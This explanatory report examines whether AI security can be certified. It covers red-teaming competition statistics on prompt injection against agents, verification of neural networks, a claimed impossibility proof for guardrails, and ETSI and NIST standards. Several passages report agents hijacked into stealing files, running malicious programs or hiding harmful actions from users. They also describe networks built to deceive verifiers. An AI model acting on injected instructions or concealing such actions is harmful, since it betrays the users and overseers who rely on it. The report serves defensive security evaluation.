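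The competition, however, offers some evidence for the constant rate in the formula. Over a few weeks, participants of mixed ability succeeded against each model at a roughly steady pace. Several models did begin to fail faster partway through, possibly because participants had found an effective attack and started reusing it.

Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. The NIST centre tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks, where attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. If every try had an independent 57% chance, practically all the attacks would have worked at least once, but only 80% did. Some attacks evidently fail almost every time in a given situation, however often the attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly.

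A buyer therefore can't tell from an average success rate whether any one attack works reliably. A rate of 1% across 100 attacks could mean that each attack works once in 100 tries, or that one works every time and the others never do. In the second case, anyone who learns which attack works will succeed at the first attempt. A laboratory can distinguish the two cases by running each attack several times and reporting the results for each separately, which costs more than running each attack once.

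### Why two laboratories can disagree

A certificate should not depend on which laboratory the supplier hires, but laboratories can disagree by chance. Suppose attacks on a product have a true success rate of exactly 2%, and two equally good laboratories each make 600 attempts and pass the product if at most 12 succeed. Each passes it a little more than half the time, so they reach opposite verdicts in almost half of all cases. More tests reduce disagreement about products that are clearly above or below the limit, but laboratories will still often disagree about a product right on the limit, however many tests they run.

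The way a success rate is defined can change it more than chance does. The competition's organisers divided successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Participants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, so a laboratory that divided the same successes by those submissions would report 12.8%. Requiring concealment also affects the measured rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its official rate was roughly half that because in about half of those cases its answer to the user didn't meet the other criteria.

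*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of this from research on jailbreaks. In one published comparison, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method had one attempt. With 392 independent attempts, even a method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. When the team put harmful requests to an older model 50 times each without a jailbreak, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Other researchers had reported a similar rate, 88%, for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though the two teams judged success differently.

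Somebody also has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and laboratories often leave that to another language model. The measured rate is then

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it mistakes for successes × (1 − true rate)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The problem is worse at the very low rates that a certificate would need. A judge that wrongly reports a success once in every 1,000 failed attacks would report about 58 successes in 58,400 tests of a perfect product, and people would have to check each one. A judge that overlooks real successes is more dangerous, because the laboratory sees no reported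 successes and has no reason to check anything.

A second laboratory may fail to reproduce a successful attack even when it copies the attack exactly. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks and found that many failed against the same model they had broken before. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attack that works half the time is still a serious weakness, even if the second laboratory's first attempt fails.

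Better definitions, more repetitions and human checks can remove much of this disagreement. The testers' skill is harder to standardise. If a standard prescribes the exact attacks, any competent laboratory can repeat the test, but the result covers only attacks that suppliers already know about and can train against. If a standard requires testers to invent their own attacks, the result is more relevant to security but depends more on who did the work. Tramèr and colleagues thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues have since had considerable success with general automated methods, but they too adjusted their methods to each defence, and they still recommend human testers. A standard could fix the testers' time, access and qualifications and let them choose the attacks. Two laboratories would then make a similar effort, though their testers might still differ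 in skill.

### The missing pass mark

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how low the attack success rate must be for certification. Researchers have not agreed on a method of measurement, let alone a threshold. Talluri finds no single procedure that works across ordinary models, models with built-in randomness, models that handle several kinds of input, and agents. In 2026, DARPA was still asking researchers, through AI Forge, for benchmarks good enough for high-stakes certification.

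The right pass mark depends on what a successful attack does. The 57% average in the NIST test covers five tasks, which ranged from sending a stranger a harmless e-mail to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks that aimed to steal data succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage, while running a malicious program was both easy and serious. A single pass mark for the average would let a supplier offset a dangerous weakness by resisting trivial attacks. Separate limits for each kind of harm would prevent this, but each would need its own large set of tests.

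The acceptable level of risk also depends on how many people use the product. A 5% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds may be tolerable for one customer. If 10,000 customers each face 1,000 attempts, the supplier should expect about 500 of them to suffer at least one successful attack. The customer and the public could reasonably want different limits for the same product.

A strict limit on attack success can also produce a useless product. An e-mail assistant that refuses to read any e-mail has an attack success rate of zero. The trade-off is milder in image models. Bunzel compared defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the test. A security pass mark therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the product still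 does its job.

Testing can inform certification decisions, but somebody has to judge how much risk is acceptable. Regulators make such judgements for medicines and aircraft. For AI security, they would have much poorer data on how often attackers try and how much damage they do.

### What buyers can still learn from a score

Test results can still be useful, because a buyer often has to choose between two products, and it is easier to find out which one resists attack better than how secure either one is. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that although all 13 models failed, they differed so sharply that comparing them can help users choose.

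The difference between 0.5% and 8.5% is large in practice. If the rates held for a real product, an attacker would need about 138 tries for an even chance of success against the better model and about 8 against the worse one. If the supplier noticed the suspicious messages and blocked the sender after 20, the attacker would have about a 10% chance against the better model and an 83% chance against the worse one. A model that is far from secure can therefore still be worth paying for if the rest of the product limits the number of tries.

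The ranking also seems to reflect the models more than the attackers' effort. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, who didn't know which model they were attacking, and the order stayed largely stable throughout. When the organisers tried the successful attacks on every model, attacks that had broken the strongest model worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

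The exact ranking of the models depends on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst model in the competition, yet two others did worse when the organisers reran the successful attacks. Most models, but not all, ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Developers sponsored the competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, although the organisers reduced the room for favouritism by hiding the models' names from participants. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as a measure of security in use. The results support a claim that one model is much harder to hijack than another, but not a claim based on a difference of half a percentage point.

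Laboratories could also report how many hours, queries and dollars skilled testers needed before their first successful attack. Burglary ratings for safes similarly state how long a safe resists an expert with certain tools. A hospital could use these figures to judge whether an AI product is protected against a bored teenager or against a well-funded criminal group. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they did not try to measure the effort required. They argue that a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does. That is true, but many attackers will not use that much computing power.

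The comparison with safes fails when attackers share their methods. Other attackers can copy a prompt that works against an AI product in seconds, whereas a second burglar needs about as long as the first to open a safe. An estimate of the effort needed to attack an AI product therefore describes only the work of finding the first successful attack, and it holds only until somebody publishes one.

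## Can mathematical proof replace testing?

A laboratory that attacks a system 58,400 times without success has learned only about those attacks. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can produce such proofs for image classifiers and for small networks that read a few numbers, as long as the attacker makes only slight changes to the input. They have nothing comparable for an assistant that reads e-mail. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unwanted requests, can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt.

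### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with almost any image classifier. Instead of classifying a photograph once, the computer does the following:

1. It makes many copies of the photograph and adds different random noise to each.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy.
3. It reports the most common answer.
4. It calculates, from the size of the majority, a radius within which no alteration of the photograph can change that answer.

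This works because a small alteration barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Most noisy copies of the altered photograph could just as well have come from the original, so the vote cannot shift very far. The radius is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the guaranteed radius. To measure the size of an alteration, square the change in each colour value, add up the squares and take the square root.
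- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which describes how strong it is.
- p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy.
- p_B is the same probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and showed that it is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p_A, p_B and σ alone. If an attacker moves the photograph by a distance d, the leader's share can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), and the runner-up's can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Setting these two bounds equal and solving for d gives the radius R.

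If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 99% of the noisy copies get one label while 1% get another, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. If an attacker changes the photograph by a distance of 0.5, the right label still gets at least 91% of the vote. A tie is possible only once the change reaches about 1.16.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the attacker changes all of them equally, the distance is the change multiplied by √150,528, or about 388. A radius of 1.16 therefore allows a change of 0.003 per value, about three quarters of one brightness step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so the guarantee doesn't cover making the whole picture one step brighter. Within the same radius, the attacker could instead change each value in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels by 17 steps, but a black and white sticker lies far outside it. The usual limit in attack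 tests on ImageNet photographs, 4 steps per value, is also outside the radius, at a distance of about 6.1. The proof doesn't cover attacks beyond the radius, though they may still fail.

In 2019, Cohen and his co-authors built a classifier that correctly labelled 49% of ImageNet photographs with a proof that no alteration smaller than 0.5 (in ℓ2 norm) would change the label. An alteration of that size, spread evenly across a photograph, changes each pixel value by a third of a step on the 0–255 brightness scale.

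Computing power also limits the radius. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, so the computer estimates them from the noisy copies and uses cautious values. Suppose all the copies get the same label, σ is 0.5, and the laboratory wants 99.9% confidence. Then 100 copies support a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies support 1.23, and 100,000 copies support 1.91. A thousand times more computing gives about two and a half times the radius. At that confidence level, up to about ten photographs in 10,000 could still have a radius that is too large. More noise also gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it obscures the picture, which lowers accuracy. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, so a supplier that saves time by running the classifier once per photograph loses it.

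### Proof by tracking ranges

Formal verification avoids the random sampling. The verifier starts with the range of inputs an attacker could produce and calculates the range of values each part of the network could output. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that doubles the first and subtracts the second must give a result between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier repeats this calculation for every layer. If the right label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no alteration within the input range can change the answer.

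But the ranges become too wide. Two neurons may depend on the same pixel, so they can't reach their extremes at once, but the simple method ignores this. Verifiers correct for it by splitting the problem into cases and proving each one separately. Every split can double the number of cases, so the verifier often runs out of time.

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. In each problem, the tool had to prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample. The winner's results on five of the 24 groups of problems show how uneven progress is:

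| Network | Parameters | Proven | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG16 has 138 million parameters, but some of those 18 problems let the attacker change only a single pixel, and the verifier had an average of 20 minutes for each. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which use the same basic design. They were about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, and the attacker could shift each colour value by only one step, yet the winner left 77 of 200 problems undecided with 100 seconds for each. The result looks somewhat worse than it is because the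 team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed this set of problems, had removed the easiest ones. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. Those proofs need checking, because the set contains hardly any networks with known counterexamples that would expose a false proof, and ten of ACT's results elsewhere in the competition were marked as wrong.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it much less accurate. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the better of two recent networks in the competition classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly, and for 35.49% there was a proof that changes of up to 8 steps per pixel value, the usual limit, couldn't cause an error. A different network, which leads in attack tests, classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. A better attack could lower the 75.28%, while the 35.49% can't fall if the verifier is right,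 but few buyers would choose the less accurate network for that guarantee.

#### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the judges counted as incorrect. The winner had one and the worst tool had 955, most of which probably came from a single bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require each verifier to produce a proof that others can check. A certifier would want this too, because it could then trust a small checking program instead of a large, complicated verifier.

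A correct proof can also fail to describe the network that customers use, because the proof assumes exact numbers and computers round them. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ leaves it unchanged, so 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 or 1 depending on which operation the computer does first. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find an altered image that fooled a classifier within the guaranteed radius.

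Such accidents are less worrying than sabotage. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) pointed out that a seller can design a network to mislead the verifier a buyer relies on to decide whether to accept it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

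To remedy this, a verifier can round every range outwards, or developers can use networks that calculate with whole numbers. But Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the network as it runs takes much more computing, and the verifiers already run out of time. A certificate based on a proof would therefore have to name the hardware and software as well as the network.

### Does a guaranteed radius make a system secure?

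Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness doesn't yet make a system secure, even when the mathematics and the code are both right. Their main objection is that a radius does not show whether somebody has already tampered with the image. A classifier's wrong label can be very stable. For example, with σ at 0.5, a program that ignores its input and always gives the same label to 75% of noisy copies would get a radius of about 0.34 for every picture. Attackers can also aim for stable errors. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measured the strength of an altered image by the guaranteed radius around its wrong label.

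Defenders of the method can answer part of this. If the image that arrives has a radius of 1.16 and the attacker could have changed it by at most 1, then the original image would have received the same label, whether or not that label is correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known limit. Their objection is still serious because deployed systems seldom face such an attacker. When someone puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, nobody measures how much it changes the image.

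Their second objection is that the radius helps attackers by showing them where it is pointless to search. They suggest showing it only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder an ordinary customer, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the radius. Knowing the radius doesn't invalidate the proof; it only helps the attacker find an attack outside the radius sooner.

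The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring an alteration. Cullen and colleagues prove how much protection is left when the attacker uses another measure. Their result covers the brightness example, in which a radius of 1.16 shrinks to 0.003 if the attacker's limit applies to each value separately. Turning a photograph by a few degrees changes thousands of values, although a person hardly notices. Researchers have begun to prove robustness against such changes directly. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a moving camera, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 cases. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and a robot crossing a room would need proofs for larger ones.

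Buyers may also find the number hard to interpret. A radius of 2 might contain every picture in one collection and only one picture in another. This is much less of a problem when the inputs are physical quantities, because an engineer can say how far off an aircraft sensor might be and ask for proof over exactly that range. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition have five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and three tools settled all 186 problems. The 47 counterexamples also gave the engineers specific cases to correct.

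Finally, Cullen and colleagues worry that a company that believes its model is certified may neglect other precautions, even though the method does not cover backdoors or model theft and most of the code is at an early stage. They call the likely result security theatre. Some researchers would reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement and that their papers are for specialists. That is fair for a research paper, but a salesperson will quote only the word "certified". The worry is more about the label than the mathematics, so suppliers could largely address it by stating the radius, the kind of alteration and the share of images covered.

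### Why there is no such guarantee for meaning

Researchers can at least define a small change to a photograph, but in text the size of a change has little to do with its effect. "Send the file" and "do not send the file" differ by two words, while two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads) and changes of meaning.

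Researchers can prove that a classifier's answer will not change when a few characters or words are altered. This might be useful for a spam filter, but a prompt injection may add a whole paragraph to an e-mail. Trying every possible text is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ different texts of only 20 tokens.

It is also unclear what a proof about an AI assistant should establish. A road sign has one correct label, which a good classifier keeps when the image is altered slightly, but an assistant's summary of an e-mail should change when the e-mail changes. The assistant should follow the user's instructions, use the facts in the e-mail and ignore any orders a stranger has put in it. No one has expressed this requirement as a formula that a verifier could check.

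The sentence classifiers in the competition show the best that researchers can do at present, and its limitations. They sort sentences into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The researchers rewrote each sentence in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box that contained those lists, and the verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the boxes contained an error.

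But an attacker may think of a wording that falls outside the box. Some of the 662 errors may also be points that correspond to no sentence. And the proof covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, not the much larger language model that produces the numbers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that researchers will one day verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. They would still have to state each property before they could verify it.

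### The proof that NIST announced

Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, posted his proof in December 2025 and published it in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*). NIST concluded from it that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules, and that developers should therefore move from a "one and done" model of security to constant monitoring and updating. If this were right, a supplier could never claim that a product resists all adversarial prompts.

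The proof builds on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) sets out, Gödel showed that a consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a machine could list its rules. Weaker systems can be complete. For example, a suitable set of rules for addition alone can settle every question that can be stated in that system.

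#### The theorem and how the proof works

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a policy that classes some prompts as unacceptable and blocks them. He assumes at first that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, since one can always lengthen a bad prompt by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it. A checker C receives a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if T is true and p proves it. The main theorem is:

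For any checker C, there is a true statement T for which C(T, p) ≠ 1, whatever the proof p.

The choice of T is crucial. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable" as an example of such a statement, but he proves the theorem for a different one: every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits. He adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

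1. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, T must be true of some of them.
2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
3. That program can be short. It needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. If n is one million, log₂ n is only about 20.
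4. If the program ever found a proof, it would output x while being shorter than n bits, and T would be false. So the checker never accepts a proof of T, although T is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

#### From the theorem to jailbreaks

Vassilev's argument about program length is sound, and it proves that nobody can always establish how far a prompt can be compressed. He infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. A request for bomb-making instructions followed by a million random letters is easy to recognise, even if no one can prove that printing it takes a long program. The second step of the proof even requires a program that can pick out the blocked prompts.

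For example, a hospital chatbot could accept only three fixed questions about visiting hours and block everything else, so no adversarial prompt would get through. The theorem would still apply because the chatbot blocks infinitely many prompts, and there would be true statements about those prompts that no checker can prove.

That chatbot would have little commercial value, and a useful assistant has to accept ordinary language. Vassilev gives a good informal reason why this is dangerous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history, a student's question or a request for help with a crime, and a filter can't reliably distinguish them. He argues that a finite set of rules can't cover every way to disguise a request. He is probably right about general-purpose assistants, but his argument rests on experience with language and attacks, and the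 theorem doesn't strengthen it.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. This limit makes the number of prompts finite, so in principle a very long list could classify every one. He is right that no organisation could check them all, but that is a practical limit unrelated to Gödel. The second proof also has a flaw. In one of its two cases, T is false for every blocked prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker rejects T, even though the theorem requires a true statement. If the length limit is large enough, one can choose n to avoid that case, so the flaw looks repairable, but the repaired theorem would still be about program length.

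*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which also presents impossibility results, draws the comparison with Gödel more cautiously, only as a historical analogy.

#### Does the proof support constant updating?

NIST recommends that red teams keep looking for new adversarial prompts, that developers keep updating their guardrails, and that operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. This is good advice, supported mainly by the record of defences that new attacks have broken.

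The theorem can't show that updating guardrails works, because it applies to the new ones as much as to the old. In the paper, Vassilev writes only that adding newly discovered prompts to the policy "may be effective". He also notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method. In NIST's announcement, he compares patching an AI system with adding new statements to a mathematical theory, which brings you "back to where you started". *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes a more hopeful result from logic, in which each true statement of a certain basic kind becomes provable at some step if one keeps adding well-chosen axioms, although no machine can always choose the right way to continue. This, too, is only an analogy for AI security.

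#### Does it rule out useful certificates?

Even on NIST's reading, the proof rules out only the claim that a system resists every adversarial prompt. It does not rule out a certificate that reports how often 600 attempts succeeded, or a guaranteed radius for a photograph, which covers every alteration up to a stated size but none larger. NIST's argument is a reason to renew certificates, but new attacks and new versions of the product already justify renewal.

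*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a limit on guardrails that allow or block each program an agent tries to run on a computer. No automatic guardrail can block every program of a dangerous kind and also let every other program run. A finite list of forbidden programs cannot even block every program of the dangerous kind, since there are always more of them than the list contains.

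A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it may also block some harmless ones. A hospital could let its agent run only ten programs that somebody has checked, and an assessor could confirm that the restriction works, though it would sometimes block a useful program. Ordinary software has the same theoretical limit, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop running. Laboratories nevertheless certify encryption modules, because they need to check stated properties of only one module, not of every possible program.

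## What do the published AI security standards require?

Published AI security standards mostly require an organisation to train its staff, keep records, limit what the system can access, and test it before release. None of the main ones sets a limit on how often an attack may succeed. An assessor using them looks mainly at documents and settings. The value of the verdict then depends on whether the standard's wording is exact enough for a second assessor to reach the same verdict.

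### ETSI's baseline requirements

The main European standard began as a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security written by the UK government. Wired-Gov reports that the code went through a worldwide consultation in 2024 and that the government plans to align it with the European text. ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, published the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) still refers to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of an end-user. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

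The standard has 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 items in the April version, and the December version also has 72. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. By that wording, 49 provisions contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

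| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a requirement | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 26 | 18 | Give the system only the permissions its function needs |
| Development | 5 | 31 | 22 | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
| Deployment | 1 | 5 | 4 | Tell users about the system's limitations |
| Maintenance | 2 | 8 | 3 | Log what the system and its users do |
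| End of life | 1 | 2 | 2 | Delete data securely when retiring a model |

Many of the recommendations concern testing and maintenance, which matter most to a certifier. Only two of the six provisions on testing contain a requirement. Developers must test whatever they release, and organisations must test it again before they deploy it. ETSI only recommends independent testers, so a company can conform without ever letting an outsider attack its product.

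It also recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. If a supplier replaces the model in an e-mail assistant, assessors may disagree about whether that is a new release, which must be tested, or an update, which need not be. The system's operator must, however, tell users before updating a model.

ETSI divides these duties among developers, "system operators" who deploy the system, and "data custodians" who control its data. A hospital that buys an e-mail assistant is a system operator, so it must assess the supplier, rerun evaluations on the model it intends to use, and keep a recovery plan. Few hospitals employ anyone who can evaluate a language model, so many would have to rely on the supplier's help.

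#### Would two assessors agree?

Some provisions are easy to check. For example, developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. Assessors can calculate the file's hash and compare it with the published one, and they will all get the same answer. But a match shows only that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, so the check would not reveal a backdoor planted during training. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers arguably makes no component available and may have no hash to publish.

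Two assessors would probably also agree about the rule that developers must have tested their systems "as part of a security assessment process". Each would pass any developer that had a test report. A buyer would learn very little from their agreement, because the rule doesn't specify the attacks, the number of attempts or an acceptable result. A developer could report either of CAISI's figures for the same agent, 11% with an old attack or 81% with a new one, and satisfy the rule.

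Assessors could easily disagree about the requirement closest to a promise of security, which is that developers and operators must ensure that their systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". A strict assessor would have to fail all 13 language models in the 2026 red-teaming competition, because participants broke every one. A lenient assessor could pass any product with some kind of filter. ETSI can't have intended the strict reading, since it warns elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls, though it doesn't specify how much higher.

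The rule on permissions falls between these extremes. An assessor can read the list of permissions from the settings and ask what each is for. Two assessors would both object if a hospital's e-mail assistant could open payroll records, but they might disagree about whether it needs to send mail without the user's approval. Even so, this rule may do more against prompt injection than any other in the standard, because it limits what a hijacked assistant can do. The standard's introduction mentions prompt injection, but none of its 72 provisions does. To apply them to prompt injection, an assessor has to rely on ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, which covers "specially crafted inputs".

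Operators may also consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so two hospitals could protect the same assistant quite differently and both conform.

Some vagueness is defensible in a baseline because the same text has to cover a spam filter and a medical chatbot, and no single success rate would suit both. General wording also lets an assessor deal with attacks that the committee didn't foresee. ETSI provides a separate guide with examples and planned to put the assessment details in another document.

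#### The missing companion

The standard describes that document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate AI systems against the 72 provisions, so an assessor would look there for the meaning of "withstand". Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing it, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. National bodies have therefore had to adopt the requirements before the method for checking them was available. Certifiers can still write their own methods, but those methods may differ.

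ETSI has published a more general method, TS 104 008, for checking AI systems continuously. ETSI (2026) argues that a one-time audit is no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security. It would help a certifier repeat a check after every update, for example by confirming automatically that an assistant's permissions haven't grown. Where a requirement is vague, someone still has to decide what to measure.

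### NIST's control overlays

NIST builds its AI guidance on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems of every kind. One control is "least privilege", which means giving each person or program no more access than it needs. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made selections of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

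An overlay adapts NIST's security controls to a particular technology or setting. According to NIST, people writing an overlay can select controls, modify them, set values the controls leave open and add guidance. With an overlay for AI, a hospital, for example, doesn't have to work out for itself what "least privilege" means for a program that trains a model. NIST doesn't require anyone to use an overlay.

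On 20 October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" in the name of its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project and shortened the acronym to COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. For the developers' overlay, NIST (2025) proposed linking the SP 800-53 catalogue to its existing guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models.

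#### What the first overlay contains

In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It deals with two examples, a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applications. NIST develops each overlay in three steps:

1. Match the attacks in its taxonomy to the controls that could prevent or limit them.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation should already have. NIST assumes that it has implemented the moderate baseline.
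3. Adapt the controls to the use case.

The outline covers 11 sample controls, five already in the moderate baseline and six additions. NIST explains how each control applies to AI. It fills in a blank in the text of only one control and does not change the requirements of any.

NIST completed only one blank, which covers how often to scan for vulnerabilities. It recommends scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so the organisation still has to choose the intervals. If a company changed its model and didn't scan it, two assessors would agree that it had broken the rule, provided they agreed that the change was significant.

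The control on quality metrics comes closest to setting a pass mark. NIST suggests that organisations set benchmarks for resistance to known attack types and expects them not to deploy a model that misses its targets. But each organisation sets its own targets, so a firm that accepts a 30% attack success rate can meet the control as fully as one that accepts 1%.

Another control requires organisations to check that incoming data contains no system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This is reasonable for machine temperature readings, which have a fixed format, but less convincing for job applications, where anyone can hide an instruction in ordinary prose. It would also be a poor model for the overlay on generative AI.

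The overlays have one advantage over ETSI's standard. Next to each control, NIST lists the taxonomy codes of the attacks it addresses. An assessor worried about stolen training data can look up the relevant controls and ask for evidence on each. The outline also names nearly 50 other candidate controls, including penetration testing (hiring people to break in) and checks on the system's input, so the finished overlay may be more demanding than the samples.

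#### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a planning guide based on its Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the framework's 106 outcomes and adds advice on securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI.

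For each subject, Megas and colleagues give every outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). One high-priority outcome for securing AI is that an organisation knows which of its services depend on AI and tells the relevant teams. An assessor could, for example, compare a hospital's list of those services with the systems in use. This would show whether the hospital knows where it is exposed, but not how well the systems would resist an attack. For many other outcomes, they advise only that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

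Megas and colleagues wrote their guide to help organisations decide what to do first, and they call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise". That is reasonable for such a guide, but subjective priorities would be a poor basis for a certificate, and they don't present them as one. The guide has no legal force, although Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to use it as a benchmark.

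#### What exists in late 2026

NIST hoped to issue a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. At the start of December 2026, its project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST also planned a fuller public draft of the Cyber AI Profile for 2026, but in mid-November *Cyber SI Profile*, the page for the renamed project, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

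| Document | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements | Final |
| ETSI TS 104 216 | Assessing those requirements | In development in January; apparently unpublished |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Continuous assessment in general | Published |
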